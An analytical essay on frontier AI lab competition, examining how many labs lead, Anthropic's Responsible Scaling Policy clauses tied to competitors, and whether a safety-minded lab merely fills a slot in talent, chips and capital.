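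By October there were arguably three leading developers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch index, and that Google, with a score of 166, was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in the November *Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. From 2024 to early 2026 the frontier rose by about 15 points a year, and at that pace the 8 points between Google's score and the new record would take more than six months to gain. This does not show that Google lost half a year in three weeks, because the conversion from points to months is out of date. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, so a point now probably takes less time to gain.

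The Chinese developers complicate the count further. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, found in an earlier comparison that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days.

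With a cut-off of three months, or about 91 days, Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, is outside the leading group by two days. With a cut-off of six months, Moonshot is well inside the group and Amazon is inside by less than a week. If xAI's position had not changed since the spring, its place in the six-month group would depend on whose estimate one accepted. People can therefore count anywhere from two to six or more labs at the frontier without making a factual mistake.

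The result also depends on which skill is tested. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues add that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so it is a mistake to measure several years of models with one set of tests. Public scores also leave out unreleased models. According to Axios, the leading labs had more capable unreleased systems, some of which they considered too sensitive to release.

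A lab outside the cut-off can still be dangerous. Distance from the leader is a relative measure, and a model six months behind a very capable one may be very capable itself. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Two leading labs or three

In 2026 a forum member asked whether humanity would be less likely to go extinct if OpenAI forcibly took over Anthropic, a deliberately brutal way of asking whether fewer leading labs would be safer. The member thought not, because OpenAI's leaders seemed less trustworthy than Anthropic's and the other players would keep the race going. But the member thought it would help if Alphabet, Google's parent company, took over both, because this would calm the race a good deal and because Alphabet has better security and less commercial need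 for urgent advances. In hindsight, the member considered founding Anthropic a good decision and founding OpenAI a bad one.

Another member saw a mistake in the first answer. The race can end only if all but one of the big companies drop out. Two of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have to leave, so if Anthropic is gone, only one more has to. The first answer assumed that everybody would "do nothing forever" after the takeover. The objector compared this to the argument of researchers at AI companies who say that quitting is pointless because somebody identical would replace them.

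Some invented numbers show the force of the objection. Suppose each lab has an independent 20 percent chance of dropping out over some period, through regulation, agreement or failure, and the race ends when at most one is left. With three labs, the chance that at least two drop out is about 10 percent. With two labs, the chance that at least one drops out is 36 percent. Removing one of the three labs therefore leaves the other two racing but more than triples the chance that something else ends the race.

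The first member is also right about other players. Under the same model, if xAI, Meta and one Chinese developer also belong in the race, removing one lab takes the number from six to five and raises the chance that the race ends from about 0.2 percent to about 0.7 percent. That is a bigger proportional improvement, but only half a percentage point. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which labs to count, because people can reasonably hope to get from three labs down to one, but not from six.

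Several replies disputed the assumption that the remaining labs would be as easy to stop as before. The first member argued that it is easier to destroy a hundred companies with one employee each than one company with a hundred employees. Someone else compared the labs to two snowballs rolling downhill, which may collide and slow each other down, whereas if one is stopped, the other may grow until nobody can stop it. In the numerical example, each remaining lab's chance of dropping out would have to fall from 20 percent to about 5 percent before two labs became as hard to stop as three. The objector did not distinguish between a merger and a world without Anthropic, but such a large fall is easier to imagine after a merger, which would give OpenAI all of Anthropic's researchers and chips, than if nobody had founded Anthropic.

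Another argument for two labs concerned incentives. Suppose a lab's spending on safety brings a benefit only if that lab wins the race. Going from three evenly matched labs to two raises each lab's chance of winning from one in three to one in two, so the expected benefit of the spending rises by half. Two labs also need only one agreement, while three need three if each pair makes its own. The member who raised this called the factor of 1.5 a minimum, which is too strong. With six equal labs, removing one raises each remaining lab's chance by only a fifth. A lab that expects to win may also invest more or less in speed, depending on what it thinks its rival will do, and formal models of an AI race are partly meant to work this out.

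One participant asked why anyone would start with Anthropic, since they thought xAI and China were making the three big American labs race so hard and were also the hardest to make deals with. Someone replied that taking over xAI might speed things up, because its enormous computing capacity would go to a more competent developer. If that is right, removing a lab from the back of the group can shorten the time to dangerous systems without changing the top three.

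### A rule about being ahead

Anthropic has made its position as a leading developer part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions, starting in September 2023, required certain safeguards for models with certain capabilities, and the company presented itself as ready to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite effective February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't.

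In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. For instance, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that it was high. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to achieve. For example, a report from the research organisation RAND described the highest level of security for model weights as not currently possible.

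Anthropic gives the reason that involves competitors in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

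The argument conflates rank with distance. If the leader pauses for long enough, another developer takes the lead by definition, just as D became third when C closed, but this doesn't make the new leader any faster. If A pauses and B overtakes it, the frontier advances at B's speed and the world reaches each new capability later than it would have. The new leader is the next most capable developer, which isn't necessarily the one with the weakest protections.

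The claim about safety research concerns a lab's distance from the frontier, and it is more convincing. Some research needs access to frontier models, and a lab that falls far enough behind no longer has one of its own to study. How much a lab loses depends on how long it pauses. A lab six weeks behind has lost very little, while one two years behind may have lost most of its staff as well.

### The clauses about competitors

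Appendix A of version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

The commitment under the heading "Anthropic in the lead" applies when the company has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead".

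Although the heading refers to rank, the rule depends on the size of the lead, so a company can be first by a week and have no obligation under this clause. Anthropic doesn't say how many months count as "significant" or "soon". If it were six months ahead and considered any lead over three months significant, the clause could delay it by three months at most, assuming its rivals kept up their speed. Amodei puts the usual distance between American frontier companies at a few months or less, so the longest delay the clause could require would normally be short.

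A different commitment covers the case where competitors have strong safety measures. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have built or will soon build a highly capable model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can. The number of competitors matters because the commitment doesn't apply if even one of them can't make that argument. Suppose each relevant competitor has an independent 80 percent chance of making it convincingly. With two competitors, the chance that both can is 64 percent, and with five, the chance that all can is 33 percent. Whether Anthropic has to delay could therefore depend on whether xAI is three months behind or seven, since that could determine whether xAI is counted.

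The remaining commitment, "general upleveling", has no such condition. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The two clauses that can force a delay leave a wide gap between them. Neither applies if Anthropic and several others are about to build highly capable models and one of the others is careless. People who use the slot argument usually have this situation in mind. Anthropic can still choose to wait, and its page on the policy's history records that version 3.1 made this explicit. Amodei presented the training delay of November 2026 as voluntary.

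In the policy, a model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic meets that threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding standard because it means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a doubled year must bring an 81-fold increase.

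Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on November 10, in a filing for its share sale, that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, meets the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

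The leadership clause's condition on Anthropic's own models may be met, or close to it, but its condition on competitors looks much harder to meet. OpenAI was tied for first on the Epoch index in October and Google was not far behind, so public evidence gives little reason to think that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic could rank first on every chart and still not be "in the lead" in the sense that would oblige it to slow down.

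The policy also sets a procedure for using an argument close to the slot argument. Anthropic may defend going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If it does so while judging the industry's overall risk to be high, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve.

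These are real checks, but using the word "unavoidably" takes for granted the answer to the hardest question, which is whether Anthropic's own releases add to the risk its rivals pose. If rivals train more powerful models because Anthropic has released one, Anthropic could have avoided part of that risk.

### Two verdicts on version 3

Williams and Freund assessed the February version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance institute. They disliked it at first but came to view it more positively. They worried most that losing the implied promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have credibly signaled danger, and they doubt that a published report admitting high risk would get the same reaction.

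They worried less than other critics did because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and because earlier versions already let it relax its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. In their analysis, the starting point has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules can in theory produce the same safeguards, but the burden of proof has shifted. Most of the time nobody knows what competitors are doing, and in that case the new rule leaves off the stronger safeguards that the old rule would have kept.

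Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that no company can solve the problem alone, and they think admitting this is better than maintaining a promise Anthropic would break. They value the new public risk reports and safety goals, and point out that existing safeguards stay in place. But they think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. They also fear that some of the eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's may copy the retreat without the added openness.

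Mowshowitz is much harsher. He thinks Anthropic was bound to break its old commitments eventually, and grants that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking them. But he argues that people had relied on those commitments, and that breaking them makes it harder for labs and governments to trust each other in future. He also identifies a change that talk of competitors tends to hide. The old exception applied when another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic is now prepared to cross such a threshold first.

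Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy by saying that if all of Anthropic's competitors were transparently doing the right thing, the company would do as well or better. He saw no sense in stopping and losing relevance while others went ahead and Anthropic was adding no risk. Mowshowitz replied that "reality does not grade on a curve", and that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival is not reassuring.

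The appendix does not let Anthropic copy one careless rival, because the company's own planned safeguards still apply. Mowshowitz himself expects Anthropic to do much better than the worst of its competitors. His complaint fits Kaplan's premise better, because a developer that crosses a threshold first adds risk that nobody else was yet imposing, even if a rival would have imposed it three months later.

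## A pool of talent, compute and capital

A lab's input slot is the part of its staff, computing hardware and funding that other frontier developers would have if the lab did not exist. Defenders of safety-motivated labs often argue that the researchers would be training models somewhere anyway, and that the chips and money were already going into AI, so a careful company might as well have them.

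In a 2025 online argument about Anthropic, one participant took an extreme version of this view. The participant wrote that investors will keep paying for research and researchers will keep doing it for money, so Anthropic is only a middleman that can decide how much of the flow to handle but cannot stop it. That amounts to a d of 1 for all three inputs.

The assumption of a steady flow is more accurate over a few months than over a few years. Nobody can train an experienced researcher or build a chip plant in a month, so in the short run one developer's gain is more or less another's loss. Over several years, high salaries draw more people into the field and high chip prices lead companies to build more factories. Capital can respond fastest, since an investor can sell other assets and buy shares in an AI company within weeks. A defender thinking about next quarter and a critic thinking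 about the past five years can therefore give different values for d even if they agree on the facts.

### Three kinds of staff

What a new recruit adds to the world's work on AI capabilities depends on what they would have done instead.

- Recruits from rivals would otherwise do similar work at OpenAI, Google or another frontier developer. The lab gains a researcher, a rival loses one, and the total stays the same.
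- Recruits from safety work would otherwise study AI risk at a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. If the lab puts them on capabilities, the total rises by one and safety research elsewhere loses someone.
- Recruits from outside would otherwise be physicists, traders or ordinary programmers. The total rises by one and no AI organisation loses anybody.

Suppose the invented lab hires 600 of its 1,000 researchers from rivals, 100 from safety work and 300 from outside. If the rivals hired no replacements, d would be 0.6. But rivals do hire replacements, and if they fill 400 of the 600 vacancies with outsiders, they are only 200 researchers short and d is 0.2. Counting experience raises d again, because a newcomer can't immediately do a departing team leader's job. So calculating d requires knowing how easily the previous employers replaced the staff they lost, as well as who those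 employers were.

The person who started the 2025 argument claimed that dozens of people doing capabilities work at Anthropic would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because they believe the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. The person gave no evidence, but the claim is plausible because Anthropic recruits partly on its mission. Fifty such people among 1,000 would lower d by only 0.05, or by rather more if they hold senior positions.

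The claim is awkward for defenders, however many people it applies to. Some people are willing to do this work only because a lab has a reputation for caution, and each of them adds to the total workforce rather than replacing someone at a rival. The more unusual a lab's appeal, the less well "filling a slot" describes its hiring.

Another participant, a machine-learning expert, was the kind of person the claim is about. They had decided about ten years earlier not to advance capabilities, and could not say how much difference this had made. They'd had several good ideas years early but might have executed them badly. But just asking good questions over lunch at OpenAI might have sped the company up by 2 percent. They guessed that hundreds of other people might feel the same way about AI companies, but that the companies might have wanted to hire only ten of them. If that is roughly right,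 only a small number of people can be recruited solely by a careful lab, and the effect of recruiting them depends almost entirely on who they are.

### Who leaves for whom

There is good evidence that Anthropic hires from its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had also kept 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI.

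We can't tell from a ratio how many people moved, though. Eight to one could mean eight people and one, or 800 and 100. We also can't tell from it what share of Anthropic's staff came from universities or from companies that don't train frontier models.

The best data from 2026 come from Zeki, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25 percent of the people who had left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan that the reasons included low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. If Anthropic had not been hiring, someone who left for its shares might have stayed at DeepMind,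 but someone who was tired of building products for Google would probably have left anyway.

The other leavers' destinations are a rough guide to where Anthropic's recruits would have gone if they had left anyway. Of every 75 who went somewhere other than Anthropic, 35 went to Meta or OpenAI. If Anthropic's recruits had followed the same pattern, a little under half would now be at one of those two rivals. Many of the rest might be at new companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three other senior figures to start Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, had already raised $1.1 billion for another new company.

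DeepMind still hires about two people for every one who leaves, down from about twelve in 2023, and its research and engineering headcount has grown by 27 percent a year. OpenAI's has grown by 97 percent a year and Anthropic's by 152 percent, both from a much smaller base. Across the sector, hiring for these jobs has grown by 23 percent a year since 2022, fast enough to more than double in four years. The pool is clearly not fixed over a period that long, but we can't determine d from these figures.

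Percentages exaggerate the losses here, as they did with revenue. Nolan reports that DeepMind's share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, a drop of 62 percent. If hiring in the region grew as fast as in the whole sector, total hiring there was about 1.9 times as large in 2025–26, and DeepMind hired only about 30 percent fewer people than in 2022–23.

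A researcher who leaves a rival may not have been doing the work that worries people. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Their departure set back Google's frontier models very little if they would otherwise have gone on studying proteins, but more if Google had been about to move them to Gemini, its main family of models. Either is possible, because the Financial Times had reported that DeepMind was reassigning most of the original AlphaFold authors, some to Gemini and others to fields such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion.

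In the short run, competition for experienced people mainly raises their pay. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a hiring spree by Meta raised pay for top AI engineers, and OpenAI paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. A rival that pays such a bonus keeps its researcher but has less money for everything else, so a lab can cost its rivals money without hiring anyone from them. Over a longer period, higher pay draws more students and programmers into AI, and d falls.

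The supply of research labour may soon depend less on people. Anthropic disclosed in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which suggests that AI models already do a good deal of this work. When a lab can do more research by running more copies of a model, compute gradually replaces talent as the limit on its research.

### Karnofsky's answer

Holden Karnofsky cofounded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and joined Anthropic in 2025. That July, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* asked him whether other companies would slow down if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky thought AI progress would slow, mostly because people who now work on capabilities would stop. He didn't think rivals would relax. He argued that many of them don't believe in the risks and would welcome the news because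 it would improve their chances of winning and help their recruiting.

Karnofsky then imagined everyone in the world who shares his worries staying away from AI companies. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", and thought the remaining developers would "snap up all the investment and capital and a lot of the talent".

Karnofsky's "all" for capital and "a lot" for talent imply different displacement fractions, with d at about 1 for capital and somewhere below 1 for talent. The worried people have by assumption left the field, so the talent that rivals would take must be colleagues who don't share the worry and would work for whoever was hiring. Nobody replaces the worried people, and their absence accounts for most of the slowdown. This concedes a good deal to the critics, because it implies that a lab which attracts such people into capabilities work speeds up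 AI progress. Karnofsky says he would like progress to be slower, other things being equal, but thinks the withdrawal would be bad on balance.

A toy formula shows roughly how slight the slowdown might be. Let the speed of research be the square root of the product of talent and capital, so that doubling both doubles the speed. If 10 percent of the talent leaves for good and the remaining researchers take over all the capital, research slows by about 5 percent. If 30 percent leaves, it slows by about 16 percent. If capital shrank in the same proportion as talent, the slowdowns would be 10 and 30 percent. So Karnofsky's estimate holds up well if fairly few researchers share his worries and researchers are largely interchangeable.

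80,000 Hours points out that Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, because his wife is its president and a cofounder. His answer is still more useful than most defences of the company, because he treats people and money differently and admits that the lab adds something to the total.

### If the three leading labs stopped

A participant in the 2025 argument gave a far larger estimate, thinking that human-level AI might plausibly arrive five to ten years later if just Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind stopped. In this person's view, nobody else seemed to be pursuing it nearly as effectively. Many startups were only pretending to, Chinese developers were largely following the leaders, and Meta was on the wrong track. The participant cited o1, the OpenAI model that popularised training models to reason at length before answering. Many people had been tinkering with that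 idea, but the rest of the industry poured resources into it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked.

Another participant went further, arguing that breakthroughs at the big labs often came from a handful of people pursuing an idea that was unpopular until it succeeded. If just those few people had retired, the history of AI might have been very different. The participant gave the example of Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT model, and doubted that somebody else would have had the idea a month later if Radford had decided not to pursue it.

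These claims conflict with Karnofsky's less than they seem to, because the thought experiments remove different things. Karnofsky removes people who share a belief and leaves everyone else free to work. The five-to-ten-year estimate is for the loss of three whole organisations, including the many employees who don't share the belief, and it depends on those employees not resuming the work elsewhere. If the three labs closed and their staff could go where they liked, Meta, xAI and a dozen new companies would hire them within weeks. The estimate therefore fits a mass firing much less well than a halt in which the labs keep their people and chips but stop using them for frontier research.

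The number of labs that stop also affects d. If one lab closes, strong competitors can absorb its talent, compute and capital, but if the three strongest close together, those resources can only go to weaker developers, who may not know how to use them. So d could be close to 1 for each lab separately and well below 1 for the three combined. The first participant therefore concluded that stopping any one of them would be valuable mainly as a step toward stopping all three.

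Five to ten years now looks too long as a forecast. By December 2026 a Chinese model that anyone can download was about three months behind the frontier, and Meta had changed course. The participant could fairly reply that following is easier than leading. A developer that stays three months behind by copying whatever works might fall much further behind schedule if there were nobody to copy. The o1 example supports that reply, but it also suggests that a leader's contribution is often proof that an idea works, which a single leader can supply. If OpenAI would have released o1 anyway, removing Anthropic would not have delayed that proof.

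The argument about individuals is a more serious problem for measuring talent by headcount. If a few people produce most of the breakthroughs, a lab with a d of 0.9 by headcount could still add the one idea that matters, or deprive a rival of it. The argument doesn't support either side until someone identifies these people and works out what they would have done otherwise. In Anthropic's case, these people would include the founders, who helped scale up OpenAI's GPT models before they left.

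### Chips when everything is sold out

Almost all the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC. It also performs much of a late step called advanced packaging, which joins a processor to the fast memory it needs, and this step has been one of the tightest limits on supply. DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* gives an idea of how far ahead buyers reserve it. (CoWoS is TSMC's name for its main packaging method.)

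When every slot on the production line has a buyer, a lab that gets more chips leaves fewer for other buyers. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reported in June that packaging capacity was about 20 percent short of demand. Suppose buyers order 100 units, and TSMC can make 80 and fills 80 percent of every order. A lab that orders 10 units gets 8. If the lab disappears, the other buyers still want 90 and TSMC still sells all 80, so they receive 8 more than before, and d is 1 for this lab.

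The value of d is lower for a very big buyer. A lab that orders 30 of the 100 units gets 24, and the other buyers, who want 70, get 56. Without the lab, the others would get all 70, only 14 more, so d is about 0.58 and some capacity would stand idle. In this simple model, other buyers take everything a lab gives up as long as the lab's share of orders is no larger than the shortage. TrendForce reported that investors expected the shortage to shrink to about 10 percent by the end of 2026. At that level, d falls to about 0.26 for the big buyer and stays at 1 for the small buyer.

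The real d is lower than this for two reasons. First, some of the chips that Anthropic gives up would go to hospitals, banks, carmakers and social networks rather than to frontier labs. If frontier labs received half of them, d among frontier labs would be 0.5. Second, buyers who expect a shortage tend to order more than they need, so the true gap may be smaller than the one in the order books.

Over a longer period, the same orders that take chips from rivals lead TSMC to build more capacity. AnandTech reported in 2024 that TSMC had already planned to more than double its CoWoS capacity by the end of that year, and now intended to expand it by over 60 percent a year until at least 2026. At that rate, capacity would quadruple in three years. More recently, Wccftech cited a report that TSMC's advanced packaging output would rise from 1.3 million wafers to as many as 2 million by 2027.

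Basic economics gives a formula for how much of a lab's purchase comes from new production. Let the lab's demand push up the price of chips. Manufacturers respond by making more, and other buyers respond by buying less. If a price rise of 1 percent makes manufacturers produce S percent more and other buyers purchase B percent less, then

d = B ÷ (S + B)

When output can't change, S is 0 and d is 1. If S is 2 and B is 1, two-thirds of the lab's chips are extra production, and d is 0.33. S is close to 0 for this month's deliveries and grows as the period gets longer. B is probably small for frontier labs, which have been willing to pay very high prices for chips, so d could fall quite low once factories have had time to increase output.

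But the short run has lasted a long time. TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects shortages until 2027 and possibly beyond, despite record spending on new plants. The shortage has persisted through rapid expansion because demand has grown as fast as capacity. In such a market, a lab that buys chips leaves fewer for its rivals this year, but its orders also help pay for the plants that will supply everyone in two years.

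For chips, d is close to 1 if Anthropic closes now, because rivals would want its hardware and reserved capacity. It would be lower if nobody had founded Anthropic, because TSMC and its suppliers would have seen less demand for several years and might have built less.

### Whose money

Jaan Tallinn, who made a fortune from the video-calling company Skype, led Anthropic's first major funding round, of $124 million. In a 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said his strategy was to "displace money that doesn't care". He had been glad that a safety-focused company like Anthropic would exist, but worried that creating it was "proliferation" and would speed up the competition. By the time of the interview, he thought the strategy had failed.

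Tallinn hoped to displace other investors' money in Anthropic. Success would change who owns the company, who advises it and who receives the profits, but the lab would be the same size and its rivals would lose nothing. The slot argument depends on whether a dollar invested in Anthropic is a dollar that OpenAI or Google doesn't have, and displacing Anthropic's other investors is little evidence of that.

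Even the narrower displacement is uncertain. One of the first investors later argued online that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most alternative histories, he or she argued, venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did other companies founded by people from OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), reprinting a New York Times story, gives a different impression. Venture firms at first dismissed the company as a science project, and more than 20 of them rejected its pitch, according to Anjney Midha, who did invest. The early money came from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. If ordinary investors were that reluctant, the early backers displaced no one and made possible a lab that might not have started. Both accounts could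 be true if the founders avoided some investors and were rejected by others. The investor who argued that venture firms would have funded Anthropic did think the founders wanted to keep the profit motive out of their early strategy.

Investors are no longer reluctant to fund AI labs. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors, and OpenAI had raised more than $180 billion from roughly 230. Without Anthropic, its investors might have put the same money into OpenAI or another existing rival, a new lab, or something other than AI.

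OpenAI would not necessarily have received most of Anthropic's funding if Anthropic had not existed, because at least 95 investors have put money into both companies. They make up close to a third of Anthropic's investors and about two-fifths of OpenAI's. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes this as a break with custom, since venture firms used to back one company in a new category and treated investing in its direct competitor as a conflict of interest. Under that custom, a firm that invested in Anthropic would not also invest in OpenAI, so d for its money was high. Now a firm can invest in both, and two firms that ran short of money for AI raised more. Sound Ventures, which had already invested in OpenAI, obtained permission from both chief executives to invest in Anthropic, and soon afterwards raised a new fund dedicated to AI. Menlo Ventures raised $750 million from many smaller investors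 for a special fund to buy more of Anthropic.

Some of the 95 bought their shares from employees or earlier investors, so their money never reached the lab. An investor in both companies might also have put more into OpenAI if Anthropic had not existed. The overlap is good evidence against a d of 1 for capital, but it doesn't show that d is 0.

New labs raise money easily too. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that AI companies received $102 billion of the $159 billion that startups raised worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. A record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each. Safe Superintelligence, a young lab, raised $5 billion, and five of the eight companies that raised $3 billion or more were less than about four years old. So a replacement lab could probably raise the money it needed. But these companies raised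 their money while Anthropic was raising tens of billions, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't keeping funding from them.

The remaining possibility is that investors took the money from something other than AI. American figures allow a partial check. The table combines NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026), from the venture capital industry's trade association, with SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026. The 2024 amounts and the 2025 split are calculated from the yearbook's growth rate and percentages.

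| Period | All US venture investment | AI companies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $212 billion | $108 billion | $104 billion |
| 2025 | $320 billion | $209 billion | $111 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $413 billion | $356 billion | $57 billion |

Investment in companies outside AI stayed at a little over $100 billion a year, while investment in AI companies rose from $108 billion in a year to $356 billion in six months. Other startups might have received somewhat more without the AI boom, but money diverted from them can't have been the main source of AI funding, because AI companies raised more than three times as much in those six months as all other startups did in the whole of 2025.

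Most of the new money therefore came from outside the usual market for startups. The investors in Anthropic and OpenAI include hedge funds, the sovereign wealth funds of Middle Eastern states, and large technology companies, which would have used the money in different ways. A sovereign wealth fund might have bought bonds or property, in which case its investment in Anthropic took nothing from any rival. Google might have spent the money on its own models. One forum member thought that diverting funds and computing power from Google and Meta to Anthropic was good for this reason, but was open to changing their mind if they knew more about how Google allocates its resources. This allocation matters because if Google gives its own researchers everything they can use and invests what is left over, d is near 0 for Google's money as well.

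Karnofsky's claim that others would take "all" the capital therefore seems too strong when applied to the founding of a lab, though it could be more accurate if a lab withdrew today and its investors still wanted to own part of the AI industry. In the long run, the amount of capital depends on what investors expect to earn, so a successful lab can attract money to the whole field. If Anthropic's growth persuaded investors to buy shares in OpenAI, d for capital is negative.

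Money and chips also overlap. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have taken stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI and signed large contracts to supply them with chips or cloud computing. When a cloud company invests a billion dollars in a lab and the lab spends it on that company's data centres, the lab has in effect received chips. Counting the investment and the chips as two inputs would double the apparent displacement. If the data centres are full, the loss falls on other customers, who have to wait.

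Some defenders compare total spending on capabilities and safety instead of asking who loses resources to a new company. A participant in the 2025 argument estimated that the world spent $200 billion on AI capabilities and only $0.1 billion on safety. A new company that raised these totals to $210 billion and $1 billion would increase capabilities spending by 5 percent and safety spending tenfold. This argument works even if d is 0, but only if the extra safety money is useful, which another participant denied. They argued that alignment progress depends on insights that have to come in a certain order, so money can't speed it up much, and that some safety discoveries also help capabilities. The argument also requires the new company to spend close to a tenth of its budget on safety, and the first participant offered no evidence that it would.

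### Meta

Meta's case suggests that a lab's inputs do not determine its place among AI labs. Meta is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, and advertising profits pay for much of its research. It has also recruited aggressively, and more of DeepMind's leavers went to Meta than to OpenAI in the year to August 2026. Yet Muse Wonder, a model Meta introduced in October 2026, scored 44 on the Intelligence Index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November.

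The comparison is a little unfair to Meta. The score of 44 is for the ordinary version of its model, and a version called Muse Wonder Full is more capable. Meta also uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram rather than to train frontier models. Chips and researchers take time to produce results, so a model released in October 2026 partly reflects what Meta had a year earlier. Even so, 21 points is a wide gap for a company with that much hardware.

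Part of the explanation may be that labs can buy chips more reliably than they can buy a stable team. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) includes Meta among the labs that have struggled to keep researchers after spending heavily to attract them. According to Zeki, Meta hired three people for every one who left in 2025, compared with 22 at Anthropic. New companies have had the same trouble. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes a series of departures from Thinking Machines. By August, four of its cofounders had left within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

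For the slot argument, this means that d for inputs and d for capabilities can differ a great deal. If a safety-motivated lab closes and a rival takes over all its chips, d for compute is 1, but the rival may do much less with them. The toy formula from before, in which research speed is the square root of the product of talent and capital, shows the possible range when chips stand in for capital. A careful lab with 4 units of talent and 4 of chips has a speed of 4, and a rival with 1 unit of talent and 9 of chips has a speed of 3. If the careful lab closes and the rival gets only its chips, the rival's speed rises to about 3.6, still below the careful lab's 4. If the rival gets the researchers too, its speed rises to about 8.1, which exceeds the two labs' original combined speed of 7.

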